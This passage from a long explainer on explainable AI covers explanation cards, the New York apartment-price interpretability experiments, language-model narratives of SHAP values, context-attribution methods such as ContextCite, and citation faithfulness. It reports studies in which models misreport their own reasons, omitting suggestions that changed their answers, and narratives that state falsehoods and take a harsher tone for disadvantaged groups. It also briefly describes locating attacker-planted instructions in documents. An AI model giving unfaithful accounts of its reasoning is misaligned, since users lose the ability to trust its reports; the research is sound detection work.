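Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model to find out. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small change to one feature affects the output. The developer can try n random values near the original and see whether the output ever changes by more than a tolerance ε. If δ is the largest change tried and the output can't change by more than L per unit, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

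1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a tolerance of 1% and changes of up to 5%, five runs of the model give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same check takes about 20,000 runs.

That is still little computation for a developer, and many questions about a single loan take only one run. The lender can enter an income of 47 and the lower debt ratio that goes with it to see whether the refused applicant would be accepted. Direct tests can also answer questions that attributions can't. In 2019 women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender wasn't an input. An attribution has no row for a feature that the model doesn't use, but an investigator can still compare the limits given to women and men.

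Applicants usually can't run the model, so they still depend on the lender's choice of question, as they do with counterfactuals.

### Unstable counterfactuals and the loan card

Counterfactual explanations are a kind of direct test, because the lender has to find inputs that the model would accept. But the lender learns little about nearby inputs from testing one. Under the invented linear formula, a debt ratio of 28% or lower leads to approval, whereas a complex model might approve 28% and refuse 27%.

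Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest point with a different outcome, so no closer point would have changed the decision. It is informative even for very complex models. A weak counterfactual is any point with a different outcome that a search happens to find, and it is informative only for simpler models. The software that companies use finds weak counterfactuals.

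Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe what this means for an applicant. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account is refused a loan. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She decides to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan depends on things that the bank never said:

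- A balance above $14,000, or a higher income, won't turn the approval back into a refusal.
- The advice will still be valid when she is two years older and earns more.

She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice. In an example where models predict whether people have a high income, all of these assumptions held for a single decision tree. They failed for a random forest trained on the same data. With that model, working more hours than the explanation suggested could reverse the favourable prediction. The applicant can't tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank uses.

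An explanation card adds the missing information. The example card for a loan applicant, based on a decision tree and old German credit data, covers four points:

- The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and it suggests opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks.
- This advice holds as long as the applicant's savings are above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
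- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same decision and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is the most useful line. An applicant might well open one while saving money, and the usual counterfactual wouldn't have warned them about it. A developer might also want to know why the model reacts that way. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region of validity is informative even if the model could be any continuous function, whereas one without a region is not. If the region is tiny, the card shows that the advice is fragile.

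Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. In one of their examples, the contribution of age to a patient's predicted heart disease risk seemed to rise with age among similar patients. When they changed only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased, because the contributions of other features changed too. The card plots the contributions for the 50 most similar patients and adds two lines that show how far the prediction could move. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age. This card is much more technical than the loan card, and they hope someone will find a simpler one.

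The loan card's guarantees apply only to the model in use when the card was issued, and the bank may have trained a new one before an applicant who needs two years to save can return. Günther and colleagues could read the region of validity directly from a decision tree, but a lender with a larger model would have to do more work to find it. They argue that the cards could help companies meet the explanation duties in the EU's AI Act, but they have not yet tested the cards with applicants or doctors.

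## Apartment prices in New York: what non-experts do with weights and feature lists

Showing people a model's weights is simpler than giving them an explanation card. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tests this in four experiments, in which 3,800 non-experts estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them understand the model better, and understanding the model better doesn't always improve their decisions. It therefore matters which of these three outcomes a study measured. The apartment experiments measured understanding and decisions separately, along with people's self-reported confidence in the model.

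### Two weights or eight

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and all of them lived in the United States. The apartments came from sales on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One model used only two of them:

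price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model would therefore predict a price of $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet. A second model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. Both models accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments in the experiments when rounded to the nearest $100,000. So any difference in how people behaved came from how the researchers presented the model.

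In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups used a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone practiced on ten apartments and learned their real prices, then estimated the selling prices of twelve new ones. Before each of these estimates, people with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction.

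The final version of the paper, from 2021, gives the average gaps in dollars for the first ten of the twelve apartments, which had ordinary layouts:

| Group | Guess of the model's prediction, compared with the prediction | Own estimate, compared with the prediction | Own estimate, compared with the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
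| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column of figures measures understanding. Seeing two weights helped people a lot, but people who saw eight made worse guesses than people who saw none. Eight weights is a very short list, and most researchers would call this kind of model transparent. But to use the weights, a person has to do eight multiplications and add up the results for every apartment. One of the weights also looks wrong. The model subtracts money for each extra room, because bedrooms and bathrooms already account for much of a large apartment's value. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this weight led some people to doubt the model.

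The other columns are about decisions, and the weights made little difference to those. The researchers had expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, but found no significant difference. Having any model cut people's average error by about $100,000. People would have done better still by copying the prediction instead of adjusting it, because it was better than their own judgement. The researchers had chosen apartments for which its rounded errors averaged about $180,000.

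People who saw the two weights rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, but they didn't follow it any more closely. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, replicated the main results but not the difference in confidence.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

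The last two apartments were chosen because the models would get them wrong. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom whatever the rest of the apartment is like, so they overprice a home with too many bathrooms. The researchers invented the twelfth apartment, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000, and $700,000 of that comes from the second and third bathrooms.

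In both experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The researchers had expected them to be better at catching the mistake, since someone who can see the weight on bathrooms should be able to spot it. On the eleventh apartment, a real one-bedroom home with two bathrooms, people without a model were the most accurate, followed by those with hidden weights and then those who saw the weights.

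The third experiment, with 1,000 people, offered a clue. This time people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

If someone estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, halfway between, the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one, and relabelling the hidden model as a "Human Expert" made no difference. But showing the weights no longer did harm, perhaps because people had already looked closely at the odd apartments on their own.

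In the fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, the researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. A person who correctly guesses an inflated price may then stick to it, which could have explained the earlier result. People who saw the weights still stayed closer to the inflated prices, including for an apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved their estimates, and with it the researchers found no significant difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't.

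Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers on the screen probably distracted people from the apartment itself. This fits the results, but they did not measure attention. The formula may also have given people a ready justification for the price. To someone who has read that three bathrooms are worth $1,050,000, a price of $1.5 million may look like simple arithmetic. A warning would help in either case.

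Unusual cases have to be identified before a system can warn people about them, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do this. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and showing the weights only on request. The weights did help the researchers, who designed the traps by reading the formula and seeing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They had time, knew what a weight does and were looking for a flaw. Seeing the same two weights made the participants less likely to notice the flaw.

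The experiments covered one type of model and one housing market. Participants received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and a buyer with real money at stake might take more care.

### A few causes and a comparison

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The explanations people give or accept usually select one or two causes rather than list them all, and people tend to prefer abnormal causes.

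If you asked a person why the model's price for the twelfth apartment is so high, they would probably say that it has two bathrooms too many. That answer compares the apartment with an ordinary one-bedroom home and picks out what is strange about it. Weights can't do either, because they are the same for every apartment, but contributions can. If the baseline is a home of the same size with one bathroom, the bathrooms contribute +$700,000 and the floor area contributes 0. The experiments did not test a display like this, so their results are evidence against showing people weights, but much weaker evidence against showing them contributions.

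Miller's review also helps to explain why short lists of reasons and counterfactuals feel natural. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes, which is the comparison a counterfactual makes. But people's habit of picking out a few causes may also lead them to settle for a striking one that mattered little, so the fact that an explanation feels natural is weak evidence that it works.

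Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied a less familiar comparison, the "even if" statement. Their example is "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused." From this, the applicant learns that asking for less won't help, but not what would. Their method therefore adds a reason by changing the loan amount in ten steps, recalculating SHAP contributions at each step, and looking for another feature, such as the credit score, whose contribution grows as the loan amount's shrinks.

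Fifteen people read 32 loan scenarios and chose whether the plain statement or the one with a reason was more useful. They chose the one with a reason 80% of the time for refused loans and 69% of the time for accepted ones. The longer version contained everything in the shorter one, and the participants were judging feedback to an imaginary customer. Their choices show which version they liked, but not whether the added reason helped, because Aryal and Keane did not ask them what the customer should do next.

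### Explanations and better decisions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of earlier experiments. People who had a model's prediction with an explanation made better decisions than people working alone, but no better than people who had only the prediction.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing people explanations made no significant difference. The apartment experiments follow the same pattern. People with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone. The small test of Prescience with five anaesthetists also follows this pattern.

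These are averages over many tasks and kinds of explanation, so they don't rule out a benefit in particular cases. An explanation seems most likely to help when it reveals a mistake that the reader can recognise, as the patches of snow did for the graduate students who saw the husky classifier. The people in the apartment experiments could also recognise the mistake when they were given a warning, but nothing in the list of weights directed them to it.

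### Paragraphs written from SHAP values

Most people find a chart of contributions hard to read, so several groups now have a language model turn the numbers into a paragraph. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built a tool that sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a SHAP chart and the numbers behind it. A developer can add plain names for the features, the model's purpose, and the reader's language and level of expertise. Each explanation takes about 15 seconds and costs less than two cents.

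They tested it with five laypeople and two doctors, using a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Participants rated five statements, such as that the explanation was clear, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Explanation | Average rating, five laypeople | Average rating, two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart and a general description | 2.64 | 3.9 |
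| Chart and text with added context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople clearly preferred to have text, although even the best version scored only a little above the middle of the scale. Some valued reading it in their own language. The doctors could already read the chart and wanted the text to be short. With only seven participants, these results are very tentative, and Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also asked people only whether they felt they understood, and a fluent but wrong paragraph might produce that feeling just as well.

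In the sample text, one patient had a very high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, which contributed +0.20 to the predicted risk. The text adds that the high level may be due to alcohol, but the model has no feature for alcohol, so the SHAP values contain nothing about it. The statement is reasonable as general medical knowledge, but a patient could easily take it as something the model had detected. The text also goes through nine blood tests, while a person explaining the result would probably mention two or three. In early trials, GPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own, so the tool now supplies definitions of both.

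Some errors of this sort are easy to check automatically. *How Good Is My Story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) describes a method in which a second language model reads the paragraph and extracts each feature's value, the direction in which it pushed and its place in the ranking. A program then compares these with the original SHAP table. Suppose the invented lender sent its refused applicant this sentence: "Your debt ratio of 50% counted against you most, while your income of $35,000 helped a little." The values and ranking are right, but the sign for income is wrong, because income contributed −0.6.

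These three checks cover only what was in the table. If the sentence continued "probably because you have been borrowing to cover living costs", it would still pass all three, apart from the income sign. Additions like this are hard to avoid, because a paragraph that only repeated the table would be little easier to use than the chart.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* whether the paragraphs are equally good for everyone. They trained models on four datasets, covering credit, jobs, school results and law-school admission, and took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each. They gave the language models the three features with the largest SHAP values, each person's profile, and the averages among people with a favourable result. In one sample letter, the applicant learns that the 48 months they requested is far longer than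 the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

This comparison is easy to grasp, but it mixes two baselines. It compares the applicant with approved applicants, while the SHAP method they used normally measures contributions from the average of the training data. For the invented lender's applicant, the debt ratio contributes −1.0 compared with the average applicant. If approved applicants averaged 48%, such a letter would give the debt ratio as the main reason for the refusal and then put the applicant's 50% beside the 48%, which would make it look normal. A system could prevent this by calculating the contributions relative to approved applicants.

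The prediction models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race. Van den Bulck and colleagues sometimes told the language models these attributes, sometimes withheld them, and sometimes changed one, for example from "male" to "female", while keeping everything else about the person the same. They tested five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found significant differences between social groups in all four datasets.

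The differences had two sources. First, certain feature values led the language models to write plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. Second, when a protected attribute was disclosed, the models gave less explanation or used a more negative tone for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse results. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the attributes removed most of the rest. A lender would need to do both and also check the letters themselves, since the problem would not show up in the prediction model or the SHAP values.

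None of this work shows whether a paragraph is more useful to refused applicants than a list. The apartment experiments suggest a way to find out. Researchers could show people a letter, describe a slightly different application, ask whether the lender would accept it, and compare the answers with the model's actual decisions.

### Features that people understand

Better wording does not help if the reader doesn't know what the feature is. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan refused because the applicant's income was below 40,000 and their "character" was too low. The applicant can't do anything with the second reason without knowing how the lender defines and measures character.

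*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) proposes asking people to rate how well they understand each feature, on a five-point scale, and building the model from features that score well. The researchers tested this on two datasets, one about phone customers who switch provider and one used to predict from medical measurements whether someone smokes. Each feature got about 30 ratings. The researchers first found the eight or nine features most useful for prediction, then kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, they built a second model from the five most useful features, whether or not people understood them.

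In the smoking data, the more understandable model used age and weight in place of GGT and creatinine, a substance doctors measure to check the kidneys. Both models also used height, gender and haemoglobin. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers, was almost identical, at 75.5% and 75.4%. Rossberg and colleagues conclude that understandable features reduce accuracy very little, which is true when comparing these two sets of five. But their preliminary runs with all 24 features averaged 83.1%, about eight points higher than with five. On the phone data, five features did at least as well as all 19.

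The explanation can stay faithful because the method changes the model as well as the text. SCHUFA did something similar when it reduced its score to 12 criteria that people can look up. If a clinic kept GGT in the model but left it out of the explanation, the explanation would be easier for patients to read but would no longer describe what the model did.

Rossberg and colleagues recruited 126 people to judge the resulting explanations, which a fixed template assembled from SHAP values. One group of 59 rated each explanation on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable version scored an average of 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, and neither difference was significant. Another group of 60 saw two explanations of the same case side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the understandable version 185 times out of 300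 for the phone data and 200 times out of 300 for the smoking data.

The side-by-side comparison is more sensitive, and the preference looks real. But people were again judging their own understanding. Someone may know what "weight" means and still not know why it suggests that a person smokes. The low rating for "hearing (right)" is also somewhat puzzling, though the unit of measurement may explain it. Rossberg and colleagues say that future studies should measure what readers actually comprehend.

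### What researchers check

People who invent explanation methods rarely test them with users. In the review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% of papers proposed a new method, but only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined what their explanations should achieve. The review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common and where the apartment study appeared. Its figure for user studies is therefore too low for the whole field, but it describes the places where most new methods appear.

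In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about 59% wanted explanations to increase trust, 59% to understand patterns in data, 53% to debug a model and 9% to comply with regulations. Increasing trust is a doubtful goal by itself. In the apartment experiments, people with a model relied on it too little for the first ten apartments, which were ordinary, and too much for the last two, which were unusual. More trust would have reduced the first problem but worsened the second.

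To check their explanations, 44% of respondents compared them with expert knowledge, 38% used sanity checks and 35% used numerical measures. Comparing with expert knowledge can catch obvious errors, but it favours explanations that agree with what experts already believe, and would count against a correct report that a model relies on snow. About a quarter of respondents either did not check faithfulness or assumed it.

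Even so, 76% said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, particularly about debugging, where a developer can act on an explanation and see whether the model improves. But few of them had tested their explanations on users, so where the explanations were meant for other people, most of these answers are evidence only that the person who produced the explanation found it helpful.

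## A language model's answer and the passages it drew on

Language models can turn a table of contributions into a paragraph, but their own answers also need explaining. People often give a model documents to answer from, such as news articles or a patient's notes, and many chatbots search for documents themselves. Readers then want to know which passage an answer came from.

The input is now a long text, which the model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole document. Many methods use sentences, because a word rarely means much alone and a document may take too long to check.

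The output is also a text, so there is no single score to divide up. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer) = p(r₁ | documents, question) × p(r₂ | documents, question, r₁) × …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the first two tokens of the answer. An attribution method keeps the answer fixed, varies the documents and records how this probability changes. An answer with the same meaning but different wording counts as a different answer.

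The formula also shows that the earlier words of an answer are inputs to the later ones. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating credit assigned to those earlier words as an explanation of what the model took from the prompt. Suppose a document gives a man's birth year and the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the year from the document may barely affect the second sentence, because the first already contains the year.

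### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the idea behind LIME to the sentences of a text:

1. The model answers a question from the full text.
2. A program makes 32 or more shortened copies of the text, keeping each sentence with a 50% chance.
3. The model processes each copy, and the program records the probability of the original answer.
4. The program fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, using Lasso so that most weights are zero.
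5. It reports the sentences with the largest weights.

The linear model predicts the logit of the probability, log(p / (1 − p)), because a sum of weights can fall outside the range 0 to 1 and a probability can't. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have logits of 2.2, 0 and −2.2. Unlike LIME, ContextCite counts every copy equally, so its weights describe the model's behaviour across all ways of removing parts of the text, including those that remove half of it.

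In one example, Meta's Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Normally 32 results would be far too few to fit 98 weights, but they are enough here because only two sentences matter much, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the longest article in the tests, would therefore require only about 50% more copies.

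Attributing an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every sentence of the answer. Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that he sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

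### The deletion test

If a method has found the sentences an answer drew on, removing them should make that answer much less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the drop in the answer's log-probability when they remove the top one, three or five sentences. They also remove random sets of sentences and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat methods based on gradients, attention and text similarity.

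Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, reran ContextCite alongside three later methods. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage alone, and TracLLM combines similar scores with a search through long texts. TokenShapley uses Shapley-style values for single tokens. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents:

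| Method | Drop after removing the top passage, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Drop after removing the top passage, Qwen3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.66 | 0.87 | 45.20 | 0.87 |
| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 0.76 | 92.24 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 0.71 | 88.65 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.12 |

The best method depends on the model and the measure, and some measures favor particular methods. Trinh and colleagues point out that LDS measures almost exactly what ContextCite is fitted to predict, and that the drop after removing one passage is almost exactly what AttriBoT estimates. On cybersecurity questions, they instead tested whether the model could answer correctly from the top passages alone and whether it failed without them. TracLLM did best on those tests in seven of nine settings.

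ContextCite is useful for finding instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though the rate varied by model. It did so in 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B, but on Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. A person who sees the planted sentence will usually recognise the problem, as the students did with the snow behind the husky.

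### Information the model learned in training

A low score is harder to interpret. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B reads an article about the politician Robert Askin and correctly answers that he represented the Liberal Party of Australia. The highest sentence score is 0.04, compared with 34.3 for a news summary. We can't tell from the score whether the model learned Askin's party in training or the article mentions it so often that no single sentence matters.

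Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on some of the documents they would later use as context. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM then fell, and the rankings before and after training overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When they adapted the methods to distinguish passages the model had trained on from new ones, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

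They call this unfaithful, which seems too harsh. If the model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score for that passage is correct, because the answer doesn't depend on it. The danger is treating the score as a measure of how well the passage supports the answer. Software that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the one a reader needs to check the answer.

### Sentences that work together

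Linear weights also hide how sentences combine. Suppose a lender's file has one sentence giving an applicant's income as $35,000 and another giving the debt ratio as 50%. The model answers that the applicant pays $17,500 a year on debts, which requires both. In another file, two sentences each state the $17,500 figure, so either is enough. The probabilities of the answer (invented) could be:

| Sentences kept | Both needed | Either enough |
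|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the four rows count equally, an ordinary linear fit to the logits gives every sentence a weight of 2.2 in both files. Removing one sentence at a time gives each sentence 4.4 in the first file and 0 in the second, as if neither sentence in the second file mattered. Distinguishing the files properly requires another term for the pair, equal to the sentences' joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. This term is +4.4 in the first file and −4.4 in the second.

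A text with hundreds of features has far too many groups of features to test one by one. *SPEX* (2025) scales to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few groups matter, but it needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. Its method builds on their observation that when a group of features matters, the smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits gradient boosted trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important groups from the trees.

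ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25% better than a linear fit on average. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which SHAP's contributions predicted the outputs for shortened texts less accurately than the average output did. But ProxySPEX needs around 200 terms to reach its full accuracy, and 200 numbers about groups of words don't help a reader much more than a list of weights. The method is more useful to a developer who can search the terms.

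Other researchers have worked on the cost of measuring single removals. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, removing each one in turn takes 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs can depend on the permitted error ε and not on the length of the prompt. It grows in proportion to

√log(1/ε) / ε

This is about 15 for an error of 0.1 and 215 for 0.01, before a constant factor. Each run also does more work than an ordinary one, because it computes how the output responds to partly suppressing the tokens. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly enough to this suppression, an assumption Liaw and colleagues checked only on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Exact results would still give 0 to both sentences in the second file.

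### Program code and long conversations

Programmers who ask a model to write code learn little from a score for each token. So *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides the prompt into meaningful units, such as the task description or a requirement to ignore capital letters. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, leaves out different combinations of units, compares each new output with the original, and uses the similarities to compute a Shapley value for each unit. It needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models.

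FeatureSHAP was tested on prompts with added material that left the output unchanged. It gave the additions scores near zero and did better than random scores or scores from a language model. In a survey, 37 professionals found the explanations helpful, which is again a judgement of how useful the explanations seemed. A low score for a requirement can still mean either that the model ignored the requirement or that its code met it anyway.

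The birth-year problem is much more common with AI agents that work through many steps, because an answer may draw on an earlier message that drew on a document. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each message back to its sources, then those sources back to theirs. With ContextCite as the scoring method and one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

### Attention weights

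Attention weights are another candidate explanation, and they take much less compute because the model already calculates them. In a transformer, they determine how much each token takes from every token it can see. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like contributions, and researchers displayed them by colouring the words. This was especially tempting with older text classifiers that had a single layer of attention over the input.

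Jain and Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights in such classifiers often disagreed with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. An attention step computes a weighted average of values, so if two tokens both have a value of 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 adds nothing. The weights alone therefore don't show how much each token contributed, a defect they share with the invented lender's three weights.

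Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding other weights that would also work doesn't show that the actual weights are uninformative. They proposed tests for when attention is informative.

After the dispute, attention weights remain a clue that needs checking for each model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored each sentence by adding up the answer's average attention to it. In the deletion test, these scores did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. A user who sees only the coloured words can't tell whether attention is a reliable guide for their model.

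### Citations the model writes

Below an answer, a user might find numbered citations, a list of influential passages from a tool like ContextCite, or a sentence giving the model's reasons. These look alike, but the model writes its citations and reasons as text, just as it writes the rest of the answer. Only the list of influential passages comes from changing the input and measuring the effect.

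A correct list of citations can differ from a correct list of the passages that influenced the answer. If the model makes a false statement because it misreads a passage, no passage supports the statement, so none can be correctly cited. A removal test can still find the passage the model misread.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be shifted from one passage to another. Given a set of passages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into another of the passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still there.

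This happened to 14.0% of cited sentences on one set of Wikipedia questions, 14.8% on a second and 9.1% on a third, but only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The result shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that one in seven ordinary citations is wrong, since the original citation of the Ledger article was fine. Khan and Bhuyan also accept that the edited passage contained the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

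*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a citation as faithful only if the model's internal computation used the document to construct the answer. It also points out that unfaithful citations do the most harm to readers who lack the expertise to check the sources.

### The model's own account of its reasons

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why a model's account of its reasons may be unrelated to them. The model produces the account after the answer, in a further computation that may not use whatever led to the answer. This is why the Dutch data protection authority doesn't accept such accounts as explanations of a decision.

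*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these accounts match the results of removal. The researchers gave eleven leading models general-knowledge questions together with a user's suggested answer, and required each model to end by naming any information it had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if the model had rejected it at first or gave it in at least three repeats.

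Nine of the eleven models named the influential suggestions in only 1 to 31% of cases. So in at least two thirds of the cases where the suggestion had changed the answer, these models did not acknowledge it. The other two named it more freely, but often wrongly:

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

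GPT-5 mini names the suggestion nearly as often when the suggestion made no difference as when it changed the answer, so the model's statement is almost useless. The test covers short answers to questions with one added piece of information, which makes influence easy to measure. It misses influence that strengthens an answer without changing it.

A model's own accounts of a decision can also disagree. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model lists as most important with those it changes when asked for a counterfactual. The overlap was low for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6.

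Models can learn to report more accurately. Zhou and colleagues took models' own responses, replaced only the final statement with one that matched the removal test, and trained the models on the edited responses. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, which users don't see, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final answer.

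Some of this gain is easy to get without training. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. The rule fails when the answer agrees with the suggestion, since a match doesn't show whether the model would have given that answer anyway. On those cases the trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82.

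The training also transferred unevenly. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and another AI's answer was the one that influenced the model, the trained Qwen models named that answer in only 8 to 9% of cases. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a model says it relied on nothing in the prompt, users may take this as proof that it answered from its own knowledge. For important decisions, they recommend also rerunning the model with each piece of information removed, one at a time.

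## Describing single weights of a language model in words

Researchers can set weights in a language model to zero to see what changes, just as they can remove passages from its prompt, but a model has far more weights than a prompt has passages. Reading seven billion weights aloud at one per second would take about 222 years, and seven billion is small for a current language model.

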